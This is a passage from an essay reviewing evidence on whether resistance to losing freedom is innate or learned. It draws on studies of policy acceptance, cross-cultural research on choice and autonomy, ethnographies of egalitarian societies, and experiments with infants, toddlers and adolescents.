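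It is harder to say how much legitimacy helps. People do prefer it. Of the ways to get others to keep their distance, participants in *The People versus Behavioral Science* most favoured convincing them that the rule was effective and proportionate, and least favoured punishing them more. But these preferences don't show which policy would meet the least resistance. The game in which a minimum bound both players is better evidence. Fairness removed the hidden cost altogether in that game, although the cost was already small in most of the repetitions.

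Getting used to a policy seems to remove the most opposition. In Stockholm, support for charging drivers to enter the city centre rose from about a third shortly before a trial in 2006 to around 70% a few years later. *Controversial policies* (Van Wee, Annema and van Barneveld, 2023) discusses a general pattern of support for transport policies growing after they start. *Scoping review of public attitudes to government active travel interventions* finds this pattern for some British schemes to encourage walking and cycling, though not in every social group, and with little data from after the schemes began. Drivers had worried beforehand about parking and delays, so some may have changed their minds because the traffic turned out better than expected.

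People don't always get used to restrictions. *Behavioral insights during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that people in the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina considered pandemic restrictions less fair as time went on, although most never thought the measures were exaggerated. The most hated laws may also not last long enough for people to get used to them. *Reactions to policy action* points out that backlash can threaten a policy's survival as well as its adoption. For example, the US required cars of the 1974 model year not to start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. This annoyed drivers so much that Congress ended the requirement that same year. Studies of laws that have lasted for years therefore probably exaggerate how much people get used to restrictions in general.

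Millions of people who opposed smoking bans now go outside to smoke without feeling oppressed. Their resentment would not have faded like this if people had a constant drive to regain every lost freedom. It might have faded if it were an innate reaction to losing a freedom, since people also get used to cold water and loud neighbours. But it could equally have come from a learned sense of entitlement to smoke indoors, which faded as people learned not to expect it.

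## Comparisons across cultures

People who grow up in different cultures may learn to expect different freedoms and resent different restrictions, just as some smokers may have learned to expect a cigarette indoors. Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued more broadly in 1991 that Americans and Europeans tend to understand themselves through their own thoughts, feelings and wishes (an *independent self*), whereas many people in Asia understand themselves through their relationships and duties (an *interdependent self*). They wrote that for people with an interdependent self, autonomy may be "secondary to, and constrained by, the primary task of interdependence".

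Cultural psychologists who build on this work argue roughly as follows:

1. If the wish to choose for oneself were part of human nature, people everywhere would have it.
2. In much of Asia, people care less about choosing for themselves, and sometimes do better when someone they trust chooses for them.
3. So the wish comes from a particular culture, that of the Western middle class.

Self-determination theorists reply with an argument of their own:

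1. An experience is a basic need if everyone does better with it, whether or not they value it.
2. In every culture that researchers have studied, people who act willingly do better than people who act under pressure.
3. So autonomy is a basic need, and cultures differ only in how people satisfy it.

Both conclusions could be true, because cultural psychologists are mostly talking about choice and self-determination theorists about willingness. This distinction does not resolve the whole disagreement. People in some cultures might not mind losing choices, or might do well even when they act unwillingly. Self-determination theorists also risk making their claim impossible to refute if they assume that anyone who is happy without choices must have willingly accepted other people's. To avoid this, researchers have to measure willingness separately.

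### The task that mother chose

*Rethinking the Value of Choice* (Iyengar and Lepper, 1999) reported the best-known evidence that the value of choosing for oneself depends on culture. In one experiment, American children aged seven to nine worked on word puzzles. Some picked their own puzzle, an experimenter picked for others, and a third group were told that their mothers had picked. Anglo American children were most motivated when they had chosen for themselves, while Asian American children were most motivated when they thought their mothers had chosen and least motivated when the experimenter had. In a second experiment, Asian American children were more motivated when their classmates had made the choices, but not when pupils at another school had.

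All these children were growing up in the United States, so the difference probably came from what their families had taught them. This is good evidence that people learn whose choices to accept. But neither group liked having a stranger choose. A mother usually knows her child and wants the best for her, while a stranger may not, so a child who cared only about getting a good puzzle might accept her mother's choice and distrust the experimenter's. A preference derived from wanting a good puzzle can't easily explain why the Anglo American children disliked their mothers' choices, since their mothers presumably knew them just as well.

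*Who Makes the Choice* (Bao and Lam, 2008) reports a similar experiment with 58 fifth-graders in Hong Kong, but with a different result. On average, children who chose their own word search liked it more than children who thought their mothers had chosen it (5.00 against 4.32 on a six-point scale) and found more words (16.1 against 13.5). The exception was children who felt close to their mothers, who liked the puzzle about equally in both cases. An experiment with 48 children and their teachers produced the same pattern.

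Bao and Lam suggest that children who are close to an adult accept the adult's choice as their own, so they still act autonomously. This would explain why Asian American children responded well when their mothers chose and badly when strangers did. But closeness made no measurable difference to how many words the children found. Children close to their mothers also tended to rate the puzzle highly whoever had chosen it, and because the scale stopped at six, there was less room for choice to raise their ratings.

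The average difference isn't very certain either. Bao and Lam assigned one whole class to each condition, so any other difference between the classes could have produced it. They also told each class that earlier pupils had had the opposite arrangement, which may have made one class feel lucky and the other cheated.

Bao and Lam acknowledge that in these experiments they didn't measure whether the children had accepted the adults' choices. In a separate survey, they asked 99 pupils why they did their schoolwork. Pupils whose answers showed more willingness were more motivated, no matter how close they felt to their teacher. This supports the distinction between choice and autonomy, but it doesn't show that the children in the experiments willingly did the puzzles their mothers had chosen.

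Joan Miller, Rekha Das and Sharmista Chakravarthy (2011) measured this more directly by asking Americans and Indians about helping friends and relatives. Americans said they would feel less choice and satisfaction when others strongly expected them to help. Indians said they would feel about as much of both whether or not the expectation was strong. So a duty that feels like pressure to an American may feel like an ordinary wish to an Indian. Self-determination theorists predict this, but it is also a real cultural difference in which situations make people feel controlled.

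### What people count as a choice

In his doctoral dissertation, Savani (2010) argues that whether an action counts as a choice depends largely on how people interpret it. In one experiment, Indians and Americans did the same things in the laboratory, but Indians counted only about half as many of them as choices. Indians were more likely to call an action a choice when it involved responding to someone else.

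According to Brehm, people feel reactance only about freedoms they know they have. If Indians see fewer of their actions as choices, they have fewer freedoms to lose, even if they would react just as strongly to losing one. In line with this, one of the six studies in *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) found less reactance among Indians than among Americans. But people can mind losing something they never thought of as a choice. A man who drinks tea every morning without thinking about it may object when his hotel doesn't serve any.

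Parents may teach children to see choices. Stephens, Fryberg and Markus (2010), in *When Choice Does Not Equal Freedom*, argue that American parents who let their children choose and express themselves also teach them a sense of importance and entitlement. A mother who asks her two-year-old whether he wants the red cup or the blue one is teaching him that people should ask him what he wants. *The Paradoxical Consequences of Choice* (2019) proposes that long practice in choosing gives people a *choice mind-set*, so they see choices even when they have only one option.

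An independent sense of self may lead people to like choice, but there is also some experimental evidence that thinking about choice can make people feel more independent. In *The salience of choice fuels independence*, Singaporean students who had just recalled choices they had made, rather than things they had done, pictured themselves as larger than their peers and recognised words about independence faster. Remembering a few choices is, however, very different from a childhood of making them.

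Tripathi, Cervone and Savani (2018) reported a much larger difference. They asked 106 American and 106 Indian professionals, all unpaid volunteers, to judge pairs of environmental posters for as long as they liked. Some read "It's your choice!" and were told they could use their own discretion. Others were told they should look at each poster very carefully and make a sound decision. Americans spent about 23 minutes on the task after the first instructions and 5 to 8 after the second. Indians spent 4 or 5 minutes after the first and about 25 after the second.

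These differences are suspiciously large. In both countries they exceeded 2.7 standard deviations, which is more than the difference in height between men and women. If the times follow bell curves, a randomly chosen American given discretion would work longer than one given orders about 97% of the time. The equivalent figure for reactance to threatening versus mild messages was about 61%. Tripathi and colleagues randomly split their participants into halves and found the same pattern in each, but any flaw in the experiment would affect both halves. Only a new experiment with different people could show whether the result is reliable.

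Even if it is, the instructions differed in more than how much freedom they offered. Participants given orders were told to examine both the text and the pictures, which takes time. The Indian participants may have followed the instructions more faithfully. Self-determination theorists could add that Indians who follow instructions willingly are acting autonomously, since all participants knew they could leave at any time.

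This reply answers the objection to the need for autonomy but not the objection to the standard advice on supporting it, which includes offering choice and avoiding words like "should". Many Indians doubted that advice. In a second study, Tripathi and colleagues asked people which instructions would keep volunteers working longer, and 62% of Indians chose the orders, compared with 15% of Americans. This gap is much smaller than the gap in behaviour, and 38% of the Indians still preferred to offer discretion.

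### My freedom and our freedom

People who seem indifferent to their own freedom may care about a freedom they share with others. In *Culture, self and the emergence of reactance*, Jonas, Graupmann and colleagues (2009) found that people from collectivistic backgrounds reacted less than people from individualistic backgrounds to threats to their own freedom, but more to threats to a collective freedom, such as all students' access to a library. In another study, they briefly drew people's attention to either their independence or their interdependence with others, and people's anger followed the same pattern. Other researchers have often failed to reproduce the effects of such brief reminders, so the comparison between backgrounds is probably the stronger evidence.

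Reactance also depends on who makes the threat. *Reactance, the self, and its group* (2012) reports that Taiwanese students showed reactance when a threat came from outsiders but not when it came from their own group. The Asian American children showed a similar pattern, responding differently to their mothers than to the experimenter.

These findings count against the idea that only Westerners feel reactance. But the anger at collective threats may have little to do with freedom. People also get angry when outsiders insult their country or football team, though an insult doesn't take away any options. To distinguish loyalty from reactance, researchers would have to compare a restriction on the group with an equally serious harm that left its members just as free.

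Dividing people into individualists and collectivists can also be misleading. Ng and colleagues (2019) compared how Iranians and Canadians reacted to censorship of social media. Iranians showed more reactance than Canadians when the government threatened to censor, but the two groups did not differ when a student made the threat. People's experience of censorship helped to explain the difference statistically, but how independent or interdependent they felt did not.

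This fits poorly with a simple version of learned entitlement, in which people who have lived with censorship should expect less freedom and mind losing it less. It also differs from the case of smoking bans, which people came to resent less over time. Iranians may have learned from experience what censorship deprives them of, or they may have regarded it as illegitimate from the start. People can evidently learn that a freedom is valuable by being without it, and their reactance to its loss can then grow even without a culture that celebrates choice.

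### Autonomy and well-being in different countries

Valery Chirkov, Richard Ryan and colleagues designed a survey in 2003 to separate autonomy from individualism. They asked 559 people in South Korea, Turkey, Russia and the United States, mostly students, about individualistic and collectivistic practices and their reasons for following them. A student in Seoul, for example, may ask her parents before accepting a job because she values their judgement or because she fears an argument. In all four countries, people who followed their practices more willingly tended to have greater well-being, whether the practices were individualistic or collectivistic.

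In 2015 Beiwen Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Those whose need for autonomy was better satisfied reported greater well-being, and those who felt it was frustrated reported more ill-being. These links were about equally strong in all four countries. They were also no weaker among people who said they had little desire for autonomy, which supports the claim that autonomy is a need but not the claim that it is a drive.

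Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda (2018), in *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being*, pooled 22 samples from the United States and 14 from East Asia, with 12,906 participants in total. Autonomy and well-being correlated at .46, so about 65% of people with above-average autonomy would also have above-average well-being if both followed bell curves. The correlations in the two regions differed by only .05, which could be due to chance. Any real difference is probably small compared with the correlation found in both regions.

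Research on schools mostly agrees. *Autonomy is equally important across East and West* (Nalipay, King and Cai, 2020) found that among 92,325 students in eleven societies, support for autonomy was about as strongly related to achievement in East Asian societies as in Western ones. *Variations in Need Supports in Education* (Ryan, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reviews several larger comparisons. In one of these, by King and colleagues across 70 countries, students whose teachers supported their needs generally had greater well-being. The parenting meta-analysis by Bradshaw and colleagues found a similar pattern in the regions it could compare.

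The exceptions differ in direction. According to the review, Vite and colleagues found in 2024 that autonomy was slightly more strongly related to well-being among East Asian schoolchildren than among schoolchildren in North America and Northern Europe, the opposite of what Markus and Kitayama's account suggests. Li and colleagues, who used different measures, found in 2025 that autonomy mattered everywhere, but more in individualistic countries.

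Ryan and his co-authors call this "universality without uniformity". They expect the benefits of autonomy to vary in size, but think it very unlikely that anyone is harmed by support for autonomy. Evidence could refute that claim. If Indians worked less in the poster experiment because they felt less willing, that would be a serious counterexample.

Cultures differ more clearly in what makes people feel autonomous or controlled. Marbell-Pierre and colleagues compared students in Ghana and the United States in 2019. In both countries, students whose parents considered their point of view were more interested in school. In the United States, but not in Ghana, students did better when their parents let them make their own decisions. In another study, Belgian adolescents thought parents who made them feel guilty about schoolwork were as controlling as parents who used outright pressure, while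 Chinese adolescents judged the use of guilt less harshly. Both groups preferred parents who supported their autonomy.

Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires, which are hard to compare across languages. A Chinese translation of "I feel free to decide" might sound selfish where the English sounds healthy. Chen and colleagues found that the answers to different questions were related in the same way in each country. This makes it more likely that the questions measured the same thing, but people could answer consistently and still understand "free" differently. People also judge themselves against those around them, so a Korean student who says she has a lot of freedom may mean that she has more than her classmates. This can ruin a comparison of national averages, but it does less damage to correlations within each country, which these studies mainly rely on.

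Students are also a poor test of universality. Those in Istanbul and Lima go to similar institutions, watch many of the same films and may have more in common with students in Chicago than with farmers in their own countries. Finding the same correlation everywhere doesn't strengthen the evidence that autonomy causes well-being, since a cheerful outlook could inflate the correlation in any country.

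### Societies that dislike giving orders

Anthropologists have described people who respect each other's autonomy in places with little connection to the modern West. Jean Briggs lived with the Utku, a small group of Inuit in the Canadian Arctic, in the early 1960s. In *Never in Anger* (1970), she writes that they regarded independence of thought and action as a natural right and distrusted anyone who seemed to want to tell others what to do. In the Kalahari, a Ju/'hoan man told Richard Lee that his people did have headmen, since each of them was headman over himself. Kirk and Karen Endicott found that among the Batek, who hunted and gathered in the Malaysian rainforest, nobody had the authority to make other adults do things.

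The Utku traded with outsiders and had become Anglicans, but they probably did not learn to dislike orders from missionaries. The Ju/'hoansi did not learn their dislike of orders from the Batek, either. So the cultural psychologists' conclusion is too strong if they mean that respect for personal autonomy began with the Western middle class. They could still be right that this class values something more specific, such as having many options and using them to express one's personality.

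These societies also show that autonomy doesn't require much individualism. The Batek expected everyone to share food and help others. Louise Lamphere described a similar combination among the Navajo, who herd sheep and farm. They often said that another person's decision was "up to him", but they also thought people should be generous and cooperate. Adults in such communities have heavy obligations, but others don't try to enforce these by giving orders.

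The Utku also disapproved of open anger, as the title of Briggs's book, *Never in Anger*, suggests. They may have minded losing their freedom a great deal but responded by keeping away from whoever was giving the orders. A psychologist who measured reactance by asking how angry they felt might have wrongly concluded that they hardly minded. The same problem affects any comparison that relies on reported anger, including those between Europeans and East Asians.

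Other small societies expect much more obedience. Robert LeVine and colleagues found that Gusii mothers in Kenya gave their young children many commands and little praise. In 1959 Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared child-rearing in about a hundred societies. They found that societies that stored a lot of food, as herders and many farmers do, tended to raise children to be obedient and responsible, while those that stored little, as most hunters do, tended to encourage self-reliance and independence.

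This pattern suggests that adults grant children autonomy partly because it is useful. A herder's son who wanders off can lose the family's animals, while a young hunter has to make decisions that nobody else can make for him. Hunter-gatherers can also often leave a neighbour who gives orders and join another camp, so orders are hard to enforce. They may respect autonomy because of these conditions rather than an innate motive. But the same pattern would appear if everyone were born disliking orders and farmers trained their children to accept them. Some evolutionary theorists prefer an innate explanation because foragers resist anyone who tries to dominate them.

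Ethnographic evidence has its own weaknesses. Most of these anthropologists came from Western countries and may have noticed respect for autonomy because they admired it or because it contrasted with life at home. Their accounts also mainly describe what communities approve of. A community might discourage orders either because everybody hates receiving them or because a quarrel in a small camp could end in a killing.

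### What universality would show about innateness

Even if people in every society resented being ordered about, they could all have learned to resent it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that hunters everywhere throw their spears with the pointed end first, and no one thinks they have a gene for it. People everywhere could likewise notice that the people who give them orders often have different interests from their own.

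Evidence that people everywhere benefit from acting willingly would be even weaker support for an innate autonomy drive. Creatures that wanted only food and warmth would be better off looking for food, which they would do willingly, than carrying stones for someone else. Those who acted willingly would therefore be happier, even though none of them wanted autonomy. Something similar could explain much of the correlation between autonomy and well-being in humans, since people who act willingly are usually doing things that serve their other wants.

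Cultural differences don't show that a trait is learned either. Many adults in Northern Europe can digest milk and most adults in East Asia can't, and the difference is largely genetic. More often, people share an innate response and learn what sets it off. Everyone gets hungry, but only some people find the smell of roast beef appetising. The cultural psychologists' first premise therefore needs qualifying, because an innate dislike of losing freedoms could look very different among people who have learned to claim different freedoms.

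Asian American children and Taiwanese students accepted decisions by people close to them and reacted badly to those by outsiders, while Anglo American children objected to their mothers' choices too. These findings fit fairly well with the possibility that people across cultures react against control by those they don't trust, and that upbringing extends or restrains this reaction. A dedicated drive could produce it, but that would be more a drive against being at the mercy of others than a drive to make every choice oneself. General learning could also produce it, since children everywhere have many chances to learn whom to trust with a decision.

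## Studies of infants, toddlers and adolescents

Comparing age groups can show how much a response depends on learning, as long as researchers look at the same response at each age. A teenager who objects to a curfew has had years of teaching and experience, while a two-month-old has had little experience and hasn't been taught that some decisions are hers. Testing the same response in both is difficult because a two-month-old can't understand an order.

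### Babies who lose control of a picture

Lewis, Alessandri and Sullivan (1990), in *Violation of Expectancy, Loss of Control, and Anger Expressions in Young Infants*, studied 80 babies aged two to eight months. Of these, 48 could turn on a picture and music by pulling a string with one arm. The other 32 also got the picture and music, but their pulling had no effect. Alessandri, Sullivan and Lewis report in *Violation of Expectancy and Frustration in Early Infancy* that the first group pulled more and more. These babies had evidently learned what the string did. When the experimenters switched off the picture and music, the babies who had controlled them looked angrier than the others, and tended to look angry while pulling.

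As with the missing record, both groups lost the same thing, so losing the picture can't by itself explain the difference. But the babies who had pulled the string had also known when the picture would appear. They might have been just as angry if the picture had always followed a bell and then failed to appear.

Researchers can also disconnect the string from the picture but keep showing the picture, so that babies lose only their control over it. In the study Leotti and colleagues cite, four-month-olds became upset when this happened. Sullivan, Nimmapirat and Fiedler (2026), in *A framework for infants’ emerging affect-cognition interface*, write that babies in this situation pull much less and look sadder. If the picture stops appearing, they pull harder and look mainly angry. If the string works only some of the time, they pull harder and look both angrier and sadder. Babies therefore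 seem to mind losing control even when they keep the picture, but their anger accompanies attempts to get something back.

Distress at lacking control appears early, though perhaps not before any learning. According to Sullivan and colleagues, two-month-olds are equally interested in pictures they control and pictures they don't, at least for several minutes. By four months, babies without control soon fuss and cry. Their brains mature between those ages, but they also spend the two months learning that crying brings a parent and kicking shakes the cot.

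A baby's face also may not reliably show what she feels. Young babies often mix angry and sad expressions, and researchers have found it hard to match specific negative expressions to specific situations. The babies' harder pulling is easier to interpret because it shows that they wanted the picture back.

### Being held still

To be angry at being ruled, a baby has to understand that another person is imposing their will on her. A broken string has no will to impose. Sullivan and colleagues think that babies begin to recognise other people's intentions in the second half of the first year, and to judge who is dominating whom only at around two. So a four-month-old who is angry at losing a picture can't yet be angry at authority.

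In the early twentieth century, the behaviourist John B. Watson claimed that babies fly into a rage when someone hampers their movements, and that they don't have to learn this reaction. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp thought that anger in mammals was mainly a response to being held by a predator. If either was right, humans have an innate reaction to losing at least one kind of freedom.

Young babies don't reliably get angry when adults restrain them, and swaddling usually calms them. When an adult holds their arms, four- and five-month-olds sometimes struggle and look angry, but this isn't their first or most common reaction. Many look interested, perhaps because they think it's a game. Anger at restraint becomes much more common once babies can move around by themselves and do more things that an adult can interrupt.

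Even in older babies, the usual test doesn't separate anger at being restrained from anger at being kept from a toy. In the procedure that *Parental and infant predictors of infant anger and fear reactivity* describes, a baby plays with a colourful musical toy, and then his mother gently holds his arms back for 30 seconds so that he can't reach it. So far, the evidence from infants fits a general anger at being blocked from a goal, which would also explain why a toddler rages at a stuck drawer.

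### The frightening monkey

Control can also make babies less afraid. In 1978 Megan Gunnar showed one-year-olds a mechanical monkey that clapped cymbals. Some could start it by touching a panel, while for others it started on its own. Among the boys, at least, those who controlled the monkey were less afraid of it.

Gunnar's follow-up, *Control, warning signals, and distress in infancy* (1980), compared control with a warning signal in 66 one-year-olds. Control again made boys less afraid, and it made both sexes more willing to approach the toy. The signal made neither sex more willing to approach, and it made girls more afraid. Gunnar concluded that control helps for some reason other than making the toy predictable.

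However, *Effects of temporal predictability on the reactions of 1-year-olds* reports that babies were less afraid of such toys when they played on a regular schedule. Knowing how long the toy would stay quiet helped. A baby who controls the monkey also knows this, because nothing happens until she touches the panel. A warning signal could in principle give her the same information, but a one-year-old may not work out that the monkey will stay quiet when there is no signal. So control may calm babies by guaranteeing them some peace, much as the unused button may have done for Glass and Singer's volunteers.

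The 1980 paper also compared 120 babies of different ages. Control made babies touch the toy more as early as six months, but didn't reduce their crying until twelve months. Babies seem to enjoy making things happen months before control reassures them. One innate drive could have both effects if the second needed more understanding, but babies could also have learned in the intervening months that things they control are safe.

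### Barriers and forbidden toys

Sharon Brehm and Marsha Weinraub published the best-known test of reactance in toddlers in 1977. They gave two-year-olds two equally attractive toys, one beside a transparent barrier and one behind it. According to Cialdini's *Influence*, boys showed no preference when the barrier was a foot high and they could reach over it. When the barrier was two feet high and they had to walk round it, they got to the toy behind it three times as fast as to the one beside it. Girls did not react this way.

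The boys were too young to have absorbed political ideas about freedom, but they had lived for two years in homes where adults kept interesting things such as scissors, phones and biscuits out of reach. They could have learned from this that whatever is behind a barrier is worth investigating. They may also have found getting round a wall more fun than crossing open floor.

The difference between boys and girls is a problem for the idea that all humans have the same drive. Cialdini mentions a later study by Sharon Brehm which suggested that girls react mainly to restrictions that other people impose. If so, the barrier was the wrong test for girls. But researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs new evidence.

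In an earlier experiment, Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith tested what happens when a person imposes the restriction. In 1963 they told 22 children aged about four not to play with a toy they liked, and left them alone with it. After a severe threat, 14 of the children liked the toy more than before and none liked it less. The same proportion (64%, or 7 of 11) liked the toy more when the experimenters took it away without forbidding it. Although the result of the severe threat resembles reactance, the children apparently wanted a toy they had missed playing with, whether or not anyone had forbidden it. After a mild threat, only 4 of the 22 liked the toy more and 8 liked it less, perhaps because they had talked themselves out of wanting it.

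Children may react more strongly to bans once they reach school age. The textbook page *Psychological Reactance* describes a 1974 experiment by Allen and Allen in which preschool children ranked a toy lower after it was forbidden, while fourth-graders, aged nine or ten, ranked it higher. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if children were born with reactance and learned to restrain it. It would be less surprising if children first had to learn which toys they were entitled to.

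### Defiance and self-assertion in two-year-olds

Toddlers may resist orders without finding forbidden things more attractive. According to *Flirting with resistance*, psychologists became interested in "toddler negativism" in the 1920s because small children refused to answer questions on early intelligence tests. Children begin to say "no" at around 18 to 24 months, and researchers took this as a sign that the children were asserting themselves as separate people.

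Susan Crockenberg and Cindy Litman argued in 1990 that psychologists should distinguish two kinds of refusal. If a mother tells her son to put his blocks away and he answers "No, I'm still building", he is asserting himself. If he tips the rest of the blocks onto the floor, he is being defiant. In the first case he wants to do something else, but in the second he seems to want the opposite of whatever his mother wants, so only the defiance looks like an attempt to resist control as such.

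Crockenberg and Litman found that two-year-olds were more defiant when their mothers used threats, anger or force. The children complied more when their mothers said clearly what they wanted but also explained it or acknowledged the child's wishes. These results resemble the findings on controlling and supportive authority among older children, and they have the same problem, which is that a child's defiance also provokes threats. Rothbaum and Crockenberg (1995), in *Maternal Control and 2-Year-Olds Compliance and Defiance*, describe earlier findings on parenting and young children's defiance as inconsistent and often weak.

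Dix, Stewart and colleagues (2007) studied how one-year-olds and young two-year-olds reacted when their mothers controlled them. Children of supportive mothers complied more willingly, but they also defied their mothers more, as did children whose mothers controlled them in ways that left them some autonomy. Dix and colleagues concluded that defiance at this age can be a good sign, since it may come from a confident wish to control events rather than from a bad relationship.

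The finding favours some motive that children have before anyone mistreats them, because children of gentle mothers should show little defiance if it were only a reaction to harsh treatment. But learning from consequences could also explain the finding. A supportive mother sometimes changes her mind when her child objects, so the child learns that objecting works. A child whose mother never responds may give up, like the babies who stopped pulling the string when it no longer had any effect.

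If supportive parents produce more defiance in two-year-olds but controlling parents produce more in ten-year-olds, defiance has a different meaning at the two ages. Researchers who count defiance at both ages as an expression of one autonomy drive need to explain why the same kind of parenting has opposite effects.

### Whether the "terrible twos" are universal

If this defiance came from a motive that matures at a fixed age, two-year-olds everywhere should go through a rebellious period. It is not obvious that all of them do, even in Western countries. *Don't touch*, a study of toddlers between 18 and 36 months, treats a rise and fall in disobedience as only one of several possible patterns, and predicts that most children will get steadily better at leaving forbidden things alone.

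In 2003 Christine Mosier and Barbara Rogoff compared 16 Mayan families in San Pedro, Guatemala, with 16 middle-class families in Salt Lake City. Each family had a toddler and a child aged three to five, and the two often wanted the same object. In San Pedro, the older child usually let the toddler have it without being made to. Adults there thought toddlers were too young to understand other people's wishes, so they didn't hold them to the rules for older children. In Salt Lake City, mothers expected both children to share and take turns, and often had to settle disputes.

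The San Pedro toddlers nearly always got their way, yet by the age of three to five they were the ones who gave way willingly. One might expect the opposite if having choices teaches children a sense of entitlement, as Stephens and colleagues argue. The children may instead have learned from the adults that people should not force each other. In *The Cultural Nature of Human Development*, Rogoff describes Mayan children who by eight or ten cook meals, tend crops and look after the family shop.

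Toddlers in San Pedro may still have a motive to resist control, since adults there seldom tried to control them. A better test would be how they react when somebody overrules them. Jean Briggs's account of the Utku suggests that toddlers can rage even among people who hardly ever show anger. When the mother of three-year-old Saarak had a new baby, Saarak screamed at the sight of her nursing it. The adults did not scold her, because they believed small children had not yet acquired reason. But Saarak had lost her mother's breast and attention, and a child might be upset by that without caring about her freedom.

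Where adults do make demands, toddlers' responses differ between cultures. In 2004 Heidi Keller and colleagues compared children of 18 to 20 months in three countries. Children of Nso farmers in Cameroon followed instructions most readily, middle-class Greek children least readily, and Costa Rican children were in between. The Greek children were the most likely to recognise themselves in a mirror, and the Nso children the least likely. This fits Sullivan and colleagues' suggestion that struggles over power depend on a child's self-awareness, but Nso children may also have seen fewer mirrors. The comparison also shows that upbringing can influence obedience before a child's second birthday, so a response that appears at two may already reflect culture.

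Older children's willingness to help also varies across cultures. Ochs and Izquierdo (2009) describe Matsigenka children in the Peruvian Amazon who help their families without being told, and Los Angeles children whose parents beg and bargain with them over simple tasks. Yet in Jamaica, where many parents expect strict obedience, all the mothers interviewed for *Jamaican Mothers’ Perceptions of Children’s Strategies for Resisting Parental Rules and Requests* said their children had recently resisted them. Half mentioned homework and half mentioned chores. Refusal seems to be widespread, but it may not reflect a need for autonomy, since children may refuse homework simply because they dislike it.

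### Puberty and the claims of adolescents

In early adolescence, children's bodies mature, they begin to claim more decisions as their own, and they care more about what their classmates think of them. Any of these changes could make them more resistant to adults.

If puberty were the cause, resistance should rise as children mature physically. In 1998 Brett Laursen, Katherine Coy and Andrew Collins pooled studies of conflict between adolescents and parents, and found that conflicts became somewhat angrier as children matured but less frequent from early to late adolescence. *How is parental psychological control associated with adolescent mental health* (Li, Wei and Liu, 2024) surveyed 1,300 Chinese pupils aged 12 to 17. Older pupils scored barely higher on trait reactance than younger ones (r = .07), and age accounted for about half of one per cent of the variation. Boys and girls scored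 about the same, unlike the toddlers at the barrier.

Puberty happens everywhere, but Rogoff reports that only some communities think of adolescence as a rebellious time. In the United States, writers began to worry about it during the nineteenth century, as families left farms for cities and young people spent less time working alongside adults. Some scholars think adolescents quarrel with adults because society keeps them out of roles they are ready for. Rogoff quotes a 15-year-old who looked after his mother and had raised his sisters. He seems to have learned at home to see himself as a man, and he resented a teacher for treating him like a child.

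Judith Smetana's research explains why adolescents fight over some rules and accept others. She distinguishes *personal* matters, such as clothes, music and friends, from morality, safety and social custom. Adolescents mostly accept that parents may forbid stealing or dangerous driving, but they increasingly regard personal matters as their own business. Many quarrels begin when parents and adolescents classify an issue differently. A mother may see her son's messy bedroom as a breach of household rules, while he sees it as a personal matter. The sixteen-year-old whose parents banned her friend would probably resent that more than a ban on shoplifting, even if she badly wanted to shoplift.

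An innate anger at losing freedoms could produce this pattern if children learned over time which matters are theirs to decide, but a constant dislike of orders would not. Children seem to learn this partly from their peers. In 2011, Christopher Daddis found that adolescents who thought their peers made more of their own decisions wanted to make more themselves.

Rogoff cites an estimate that young people chose their own spouse in fewer than 20% of preindustrial societies. Most American adolescents would consider this the most personal decision of all. So many societies probably could not have sustained arranged marriage if every adolescent had a strong, fixed urge to choose alone. However, some may have objected but had no way to refuse.

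### Controlling parents in Belgium and China

Adolescents react to how parents use their authority as well as to what it covers. In *Rebels with a Cause?* (2015), Stijn Van Petegem and colleagues found that Belgian adolescents who saw their parents as controlling were more likely to do the opposite of what their parents wanted, partly because they felt deprived of autonomy. The researchers combined reactance theory with self-determination theory. They regard defiance as a real attempt to regain autonomy that tends to fail, because the parents' wishes still determine what the adolescent does.

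Li and colleagues found a similar link in a poor part of Hunan, where pupils who reported more psychological control by their parents tended to have higher trait reactance (r = .43). If both scores follow bell curves, about 64% of pupils with above-average psychological control would also have above-average reactance. Adolescents evidently can dislike guilt and pressure even in a culture that values obedience. But the pupils rated both their parents and themselves, which may have inflated the correlation.

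The benefits of making decisions seem to vary more between countries. Lili Qin, Eva Pomerantz and Qian Wang (2009) followed 825 American and Chinese pupils through seventh and eighth grade. Pupils in both countries made more of their own decisions as they got older. Those whose share of decisions grew faster tended to do better emotionally, especially in the United States. Much as in the comparison of Ghana with the United States, pressure seems unwelcome in both countries, while deciding for oneself matters more in one of them.

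### Healthy eating as rebellion

Adults usually tell adolescents to eat well for the sake of their health. In an experiment published in 2016, Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and colleagues tried a different reason. They had 536 American eighth-graders, aged 13 or 14, read one of several texts. One exposed how food companies manipulate people into eating junk food and target small children and the poor, and it presented healthy eating as a way to defy the companies. Other pupils read ordinary health advice or nothing about food.

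The next day the pupils chose snacks for a class party, which they had no reason to connect with the reading. Those who had read the exposé were about 11 percentage points more likely to replace at least one unhealthy snack with a healthier one, such as fruit or carrots. In a second experiment, published in 2019, 362 pupils read similar material and some defaced food advertisements to make them more truthful. Over the next three months, boys in that group bought 31% less unhealthy food and drink in the school cafeteria than boys who had received ordinary health lessons. Girls' purchases differed little between the two groups.

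Most of these pupils had probably not seen advertisements as a threat to their freedom until adults told them so. This fits Brehm's rule that people feel reactance only about freedoms they know they have, and it shows how easily someone can redirect adolescents' defiance. But the exposé also appealed to the pupils' sense of justice, and a 13-year-old who defies a big company may impress his friends. To measure the effect of autonomy alone, the experimenters would need to use an exposé in which the companies manipulated people but did not target the vulnerable, and let pupils choose their snacks in private.

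### What the ages can and cannot separate

Infants get angry when their actions stop producing an effect within months of birth, before anyone could teach them that they have rights. Defiance of other people's control emerges later, in the second year. Children who start to walk can reach the stove and the stairs, so their parents begin to forbid things just as the children are becoming able to understand prohibitions. The timing of defiance therefore doesn't show whether a new motive has matured or whether children are reacting to their first rules with the same anger they showed as infants.

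The freedoms that adolescents expect are easier to trace. In 1990 Shirley Feldman and Doreen Rosenthal asked high-school pupils at what age they expected to make various decisions for themselves. Pupils in Hong Kong gave later ages than Australian and American pupils of European descent. Chinese pupils whose families had emigrated to Australia or the United States gave ages in between. The most likely explanation is that these adolescents had adjusted their expectations to the freedoms they saw around them, although families who emigrate may have been less traditional to begin with.

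## Experiments with animals

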